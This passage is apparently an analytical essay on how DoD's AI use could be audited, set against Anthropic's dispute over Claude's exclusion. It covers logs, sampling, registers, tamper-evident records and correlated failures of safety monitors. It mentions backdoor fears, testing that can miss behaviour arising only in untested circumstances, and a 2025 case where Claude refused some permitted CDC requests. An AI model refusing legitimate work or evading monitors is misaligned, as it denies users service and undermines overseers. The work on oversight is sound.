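A supplier can still learn from people how its product is used. One of DoD's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the question to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that DoD had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei,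 told the department the company had no objection to the use. DoD took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Either way, other suppliers now have a reason not to ask how their products are used.

### What DoD could check

The department also could not verify how Anthropic had trained the model. In a memo justifying the exclusion, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Claude could have hidden biases or backdoors and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war.

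The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of tampering with a model already in use. The government no longer disputes that the company lacks backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. DoD and the cloud companies that host the models test each new version before the department approves it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers.

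DoD's stronger argument concerns future versions of Claude. An appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that DoD can't keep using old versions for ever. Anthropic also says it can influence its models before deployment. Training lets a supplier enforce a rule without seeing any prompts, because the model can refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

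Testing would probably catch refusals of that sort, because they happen in ordinary work. It is much less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in circumstances the testers did not think of, a difficulty they face with every supplier's models. The California court noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing would be insufficient for Claude in particular.

Thayer (2026) defended DoD on other grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty about operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection would apply even if DoD could verify everything about the model, because it is about who decides how the military uses it. The dissenting appeals judge thought the law was meant to address deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

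In August the California court set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law, but the exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

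### The terms other companies accepted

DoD had made the same demand of four companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift the guardrails on their models for government users in unclassified settings, according to Built In. OpenAI announced a further agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion becoming public. In an internal memo that the California court described, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and DoD had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company that had just lost the business, so this is weak evidence about how the layer works. Whether the layer would help OpenAI check anything depends on who runs it and who reads the results. The monitor on Claude sends its scores only to the government's side.

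Under Anthropic's terms, someone checking the log would have had to decide whether a prompt was part of mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and neither phrase is precise. Under the new terms, which allow "any lawful use", the checker would have to decide whether the use was lawful. That may depend on a warrant, an order or the nationality of the person concerned, and none of these has to appear in the prompt. The supplier also has less reason to ask about a use, since the contract gives it no narrower limit to enforce. The practical loss for verification is small, however, because Anthropic could not see the prompts either.

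### Whose account was it?

An auditor of GenAI.mil would have to rely on DoD's own log, with no supplier's log to compare it with. Each entry would be tied to an account rather than a person. Financial auditors have found weak access controls across much of DoD, which could make it hard to tell who wrote a prompt.

If six people in an office share one login because a colleague's access has not come through, the log will attribute all their prompts to one person. That person could then upload something forbidden and plausibly blame any of the other five. Similarly, an AI agent often works through its own account, so the log may show that the agent changed 200 supply records without showing who told it to.

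GenAI.mil may have none of these faults, particularly if it uses the central identity system that DoD is extending. DoD could easily check by comparing the leaving dates in its personnel records with the date each account last sent a prompt, which is in the log. A prompt sent after the account's owner had left would mean that somebody else was using the account or that the recorded leaving date was wrong.

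## What must be in place before AI use can be audited

Comparing staff leaving dates with a chatbot log is a good test because the result can embarrass the agency, and writing a better policy won't improve it. Many checks on AI are weaker. If an inventory form asks whether operators get enough training and lets agencies select "yes" from a menu, careful and careless agencies will probably both select it.

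The accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) how auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. His 2019 paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, explained how a check can turn into a ritual. Organisations create files and reporting lines that an auditor can inspect, and their staff come to treat those files as the facts. An office that has to prove it supervises its AI will produce signed supervision sheets. If the auditor then checks only the sheets, the audit can be done properly without establishing whether the people who signed them looked at the AI's output.

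Power doesn't think this is always harmful. The cost of a patient's care, for example, was only an idea among health economists until accountants gave hospitals a way to calculate it. Similarly, "human oversight" of AI is little more than a slogan until someone has to record who reviewed which output. His evidence also can't show how often auditing becomes a ritual. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discussed critics' complaints that his book was too centred on Britain and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning it chose cases where the effect had already appeared.

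Finance has the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, notes that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for box-ticking that could miss systemic problems. But a financial auditor can usually compare an organisation's files with something the organisation did not write, which is much harder to do for AI use.

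### How money differs from AI use

An accountant can add 40 trucks, a fuel bill and a payroll into one total because all three are recorded in dollars. If two sets of books that should match differ by $400 million, she knows that something is wrong even if nobody can say what. AI uses have no common unit. One inventory entry might cover three people who summarise emails and another a system that screens a million travellers, so adding them gives a meaningless number. An inventory of 3,600 entries therefore has no total that would look wrong if 50 were missing.

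The Treasury keeps its own record of what DoD pays out, so auditors can check DoD's books against it, even when DoD can't reconcile the two. An agency's AI use has no comparable outside record. AI companies may have some of the requests and the office network may show traces of others, but for GenAI.mil the only full log is DoD's own.

Financial auditors can ignore small errors because they set a threshold for what is material. Setting it takes judgment, since federal standards require auditors to consider a programme's visibility and sensitivity, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but they can then compare any error with it. There is no agreed equivalent for AI use. A thousand unregistered uses of a chatbot to tidy up emails might matter less than one unregistered use to choose targets, but a ranking by users, requests or cost would put the emails first.

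Property is also easier to count late than AI use is. A truck that nobody recorded in 2019 may still be in a yard today, and Reuters reported in July 2026 that the army was still uncovering old mistakes of this sort. But if nobody logged soldiers' chatbot requests in March, an auditor can't reconstruct them all in September from memories and saved files.

AI use is easier to audit than spending in one respect. DoD carries each year's closing balances into the next, so an old error can make today's figures wrong. A log of AI use has no opening balance, so an agency that starts a good log has a record worth auditing within a week, even if its earlier records were poor.

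Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because suppliers change their models and people change how they use them. They propose that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when an important one no longer holds. An opinion on financial accounts at 30 September doesn't go out of date in this way, because it covers only the accounts at that date.

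### What counts as one use, and who answers for it

GAO's 2021 accountability framework for government AI has 31 key practices on governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for auditors to ask and evidence to collect. It is a sensible guide for an auditor who already knows which system she is examining, but none of the practices is about finding systems that an agency has failed to mention. An audit of everything an agency does with AI therefore needs several other things in place first, and these depend on one another.

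An agency needs to define a "use" of AI before anyone can count uses. Suppose 12 offices share a chatbot and each uses it for the same three tasks. That could be one use (the tool), three (the tasks), 12 (the offices) or 36 (each task in each office). Any of these definitions would work if everybody adopted it. If the agency counts tasks and the auditor counts offices, the auditor will report omissions that are only differences in counting. The agency can test a definition by sending two people separately to the same offices and checking whether they count the same number of uses.

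The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board sets accounting standards for the whole government, so DoD meets this precondition for its spending. Most disputes are about unusual items, though these can still be expensive, as the dispute over lost F-35 parts showed.

Each use also needs a named owner to enter it, correct it and hand it over when they change jobs. GAO's framework calls for clear roles and delegated authority, and DoD's financial record shows why the authority matters. The department has a chief financial officer, an audit task force and an oversight committee that, according to Newsroom America, the chief financial officer chairs with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet GAO found that no Pentagon body overseeing financial management and fraud risk had enough authority to enforce its policies, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon comptroller lacks authority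 to enforce fraud-prevention policies, watchdog finds*. These bodies only partly own DoD's finances, much as an official who could register an AI tool but not switch it off would only partly own the tool.

### What 59 correct entries can prove

Once people agree on what to count and who will record it, the agency can keep a single register of AI uses. DoD has no such register of its spending because it can't list all its transactions. For the 2026 audit, according to The Straits Times, officials drew statistical samples from data that 61 core systems had supplied to the War Data Platform. Those samples can support conclusions about the records in the 61 systems, but not about payments missing from them.

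Sampling is still powerful within those limits. Suppose an agency's register lists 2,000 AI uses, and an auditor picks 59 at random, visits the offices and finds all 59 entries correct. If 5 per cent of the register were wrong, the chance of that result would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent. She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the entries are wrong. A sample of 58 would fall just short, because the chance would be 5.1 per cent. To allow for one wrong entry at the same confidence level, she would need to pick 93.

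The same sample of 59 entries would be enough for a register of 20,000, which is why sampling takes so little work. But the auditor has learned nothing about omissions. If the agency had left another 2,000 uses off the register, none of them could have been in her sample, and the result would have been the same. The agency could even improve its score by deleting the entries it was least sure about.

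### Estimating what the register leaves out

To estimate what a register of AI uses omits, an auditor needs a second source independent of the register. For spending, DoD has such sources in Treasury records, suppliers' invoices and physical assets such as trucks.

An auditor could look for AI use in purchase records, network traffic or account lists, but each is incomplete. Purchase records show the tools an agency paid for, but not free ones or AI features that suppliers added to its existing software. Network traffic shows which office computers contact AI services, but not what staff do on their phones. Account lists show who can log in to a tool, but not what they use it for.

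Suppose the register lists 200 uses. A search of network traffic, followed by calls to the offices concerned, finds 150 uses, of which 100 are on the register. The register therefore contains two-thirds of the uses the search found. If it also contains two-thirds of all the agency's uses, the agency has 300 in total. The register and the search together cover 250 different uses, so about 50 are probably on neither list. The same method can estimate unreported incidents from two overlapping lists.

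Chance alone could move the estimate by about 25 either way. A bigger risk, as with incident reports, is that the two lists are not independent. A registered use is probably more likely than an unregistered one to turn up in the search, because an official tool on office computers is easy to register and easy to detect. If staff had another 100 uses on their own phones, which neither list can capture, the auditor would still have the same counts of 200, 150 and 100 and would still estimate 300. The true total would be 400, and the register would be only half complete.

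The estimate can also be too high. Suppose 80 of the 200 registered uses run on a classified network that the search didn't cover, and the register is complete for that network. The search could then have matched only the other 120 entries, and it matched 100 of them, or five in six. If it found five in six of all uses on the ordinary network, its 150 finds imply a total of 180 there. Adding the 80 classified uses gives 260, not 300, so the register is more complete than it looked. Missed matches also make a register look less complete than it is. If the auditor overlooked 20 matches because the two lists used different names, the overlap would fall from 100 to 80 and the estimate would rise from 300 to 375.

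She can analyse the classified network separately and deal with poor matching by using a better definition of a use, but she can't do much about the phones. For most agencies, then, 300 would be closer to a minimum than a best guess, and the register would be at most two-thirds complete.

### Keeping the evidence

The register and the search can show what AI an agency uses, but not whether staff followed the rules. To check that, an auditor needs logs, and even a very detailed log may be of little use if no one kept it or if someone could have changed it. DoD has only partial evidence of this kind for its finances, and auditors often found documents missing.

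*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it without being caught. The lowest grade is an AI agent's own account of what it did. Next are logs that the agent can't change but the company running it can. Above those are records that nobody can alter later without leaving a trace, because an outsider holds something to check them against. The highest grade is for records made inside specially secured computing systems, which also protect against false entries when the record is first made.

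An agency that keeps its own log could probably reach the third of those grades fairly cheaply. Each night a program would calculate a short code from the day's log, and changing even one character of the log would change the code. The agency would send only the code to its inspector general. A year later an auditor could recalculate the code from the stored log, and if it differed, she would know that somebody had altered the log. Since nobody can read the prompts from the code, this could work for classified systems too.

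But Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that a matching code does not prove that the log was complete. They cite measurements by a company that checks public web addresses and calculates such codes for what it finds. Of 3,413 addresses, the company had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, its software had stopped at exactly its limit of about eight megabytes. A code calculated from part of a page still matches that part, so an auditor can't tell from the match that the rest is missing.

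Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include a statement of whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. For a chatbot log, the statement might say that it covers every prompt on the unclassified platform in March except those from a test group. An auditor would then know which conclusions the log can't support.

### Who does the checking

Few audits of AI systems would satisfy a financial auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on such audits, reports that most had no independent outside auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. More than 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review found over 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities and concluded that the work was closer to evaluation than to formal auditing. An agency that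 wanted its AI audited now would have no agreed standard to set for the auditor.

Outside auditors with access examine DoD's finances, including those of the two intelligence agencies whose audit reports are classified. DoD expects both agencies to receive better audit opinions in February 2027. Outside auditors could have the same kind of access to AI on classified networks.

Brundage and colleagues use aviation to show what can happen when a company checks itself. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator said they had felt undue pressure from managers. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but the Boeing figures support their point about self-checking reasonably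 well.

An auditor can also be independent of the agency and still depend on its technology. Searching tens of millions of prompts will require AI. Suppose the safeguards in a chatbot miss one forbidden request in five, and the AI that later reads the log also misses one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of forbidden requests get past both. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for related mistakes, which may well occur if both tools use the same model. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent get past both. With perfect correlation, 20 per cent do, and the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

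Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them is no more useful than two independent reviewers. A person who rechecks part of the log by hand shares no components with the model, but may still find the same cases hard.

Even a good auditor would probably miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they examine only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors of an agency's AI use could therefore aim to catch mistakes and neglect, but they should not promise to catch officials who are determined to hide something.

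### What happens when the register is wrong

DoD's financial audits have only partial consequences. Under the 2023 law that set the 2028 deadline for a clean opinion, a component that does not undergo an independent audit can lose 1.5 per cent of certain unspent funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Failing the audit does not trigger that penalty. GAO has kept DoD's financial management on its High-Risk List, a public list of programmes vulnerable to waste and fraud, since 1995. In the 2024 audit, the target date for fixing outdated financial systems slipped from 2028 to 2031.

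Penalising a refusal to be audited is still a good idea, and it would suit AI. If Congress cut an agency's funds only for AI uses that a search found missing from the register, offices would have a reason to register everything, whereas cutting funds for every reported breach would stop the reports. Judging managers by their number of open findings would work less well, because they can remove findings without fixing anything, by excluding an account, merging weaknesses or counting by hand.

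The table gives DoD's record on each precondition for money and shows who provides it, beside who might provide it for AI.

| What must be in place | DoD's record with money | Who provides it for money | Who might provide it for DoD's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of one item | Present | Federal accounting standards board | DoD, or Congress by law |
| A named owner with authority | Partial | DoD | DoD |
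| A single register | Absent | DoD | DoD |
| An independent source to check it against | Present, but DoD can't match its records to it | Treasury, suppliers | DoD's own contract, network and account data; some AI companies |
| Kept records | Partial | DoD, suppliers | DoD |
| An outside auditor with access | Present | Inspector general and private firms, every year by law | Inspector general or GAO, when they choose to look |
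| Consequences | Partial | Congress | Congress |

The three preconditions already in place depend on outsiders, and the department's own contributions are partial or absent. Outsiders have so far provided much less for AI. DoD would have to define its own AI uses, and most of the data for checking its register would also come from the department.

### Is it worth the cost?

An audit of AI use should be much cheaper than DoD's financial audit, which cost $1.7 billion to support, because nobody has to count ammunition or value buildings. If checking each of the 59 sampled entries took two days, the sample would take 118 days, or about half a year's work for one person. If registering a use took two hours a year, the 3,600 uses in the civilian inventories would take 7,200 hours, or about four full-time jobs across the government. These are guesses, and the network search would cost more, but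 even if they are far too low, the total would be much less than the work of the 1,600 auditors on DoD's accounts.

Other drawbacks are harder to measure and make a stronger objection. A complete log of what two million people ask a chatbot would be valuable to foreign spies, and suspicious managers would be tempted to search it. Staff who think someone reads everything may go back to using chatbots on their phones, where auditors can't see what they ask. Power also cites studies in which too much control weakened people's good motives. DoD's AI strategy is mostly about speed, so the department will not welcome more paperwork.

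An agency could reduce these drawbacks and still keep the audit. It could let auditors read samples of the log but bar managers from browsing it, and register each use automatically when a team gets its account. Nobody has measured what an audit of AI use would prevent. Financial audits have some known benefits, such as the $16 billion of untracked assets that DoD's components found. One department's poor records can also affect government-wide totals. GAO counts DoD's accounts among three major obstacles to an audit opinion on the whole government's accounts, and a national total of AI uses would have a similar gap.

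### Starting with the riskiest uses

A cheaper plan would be to audit only the uses that could do serious harm, since a spelling tool needs less scrutiny than a system that picks out fraud suspects. Most proposals already tend to focus on higher risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter audits for the most advanced AI companies than for the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander would reserve their method for systems that act with little supervision, such as an agent that reads and matches invoices without anyone's approval. OMB's rules also concentrate on high-impact uses.

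The agency decides which of its AI uses are high-risk, and it has less work to do when it rates a use low. The Small Business Administration's fraud-detection pilot was missing from the inventory, and managers said it was not high-impact. An auditor who looked only at the uses rated high-risk would have missed it.

Suppose an agency has 300 AI uses, all on its register. Thirty are high-risk, but the offices have rated only 20 that way. If the auditor checks only those 20, she may find nothing wrong and miss the other ten. If she also picks 59 of the 280 uses rated as ordinary at random, she has about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. She doesn't need test results or impact assessments for those 59, because a visit and a few questions about what the office does with the AI's answers would usually be enough to spot a wrong rating. This check only covers uses that are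 on the register.
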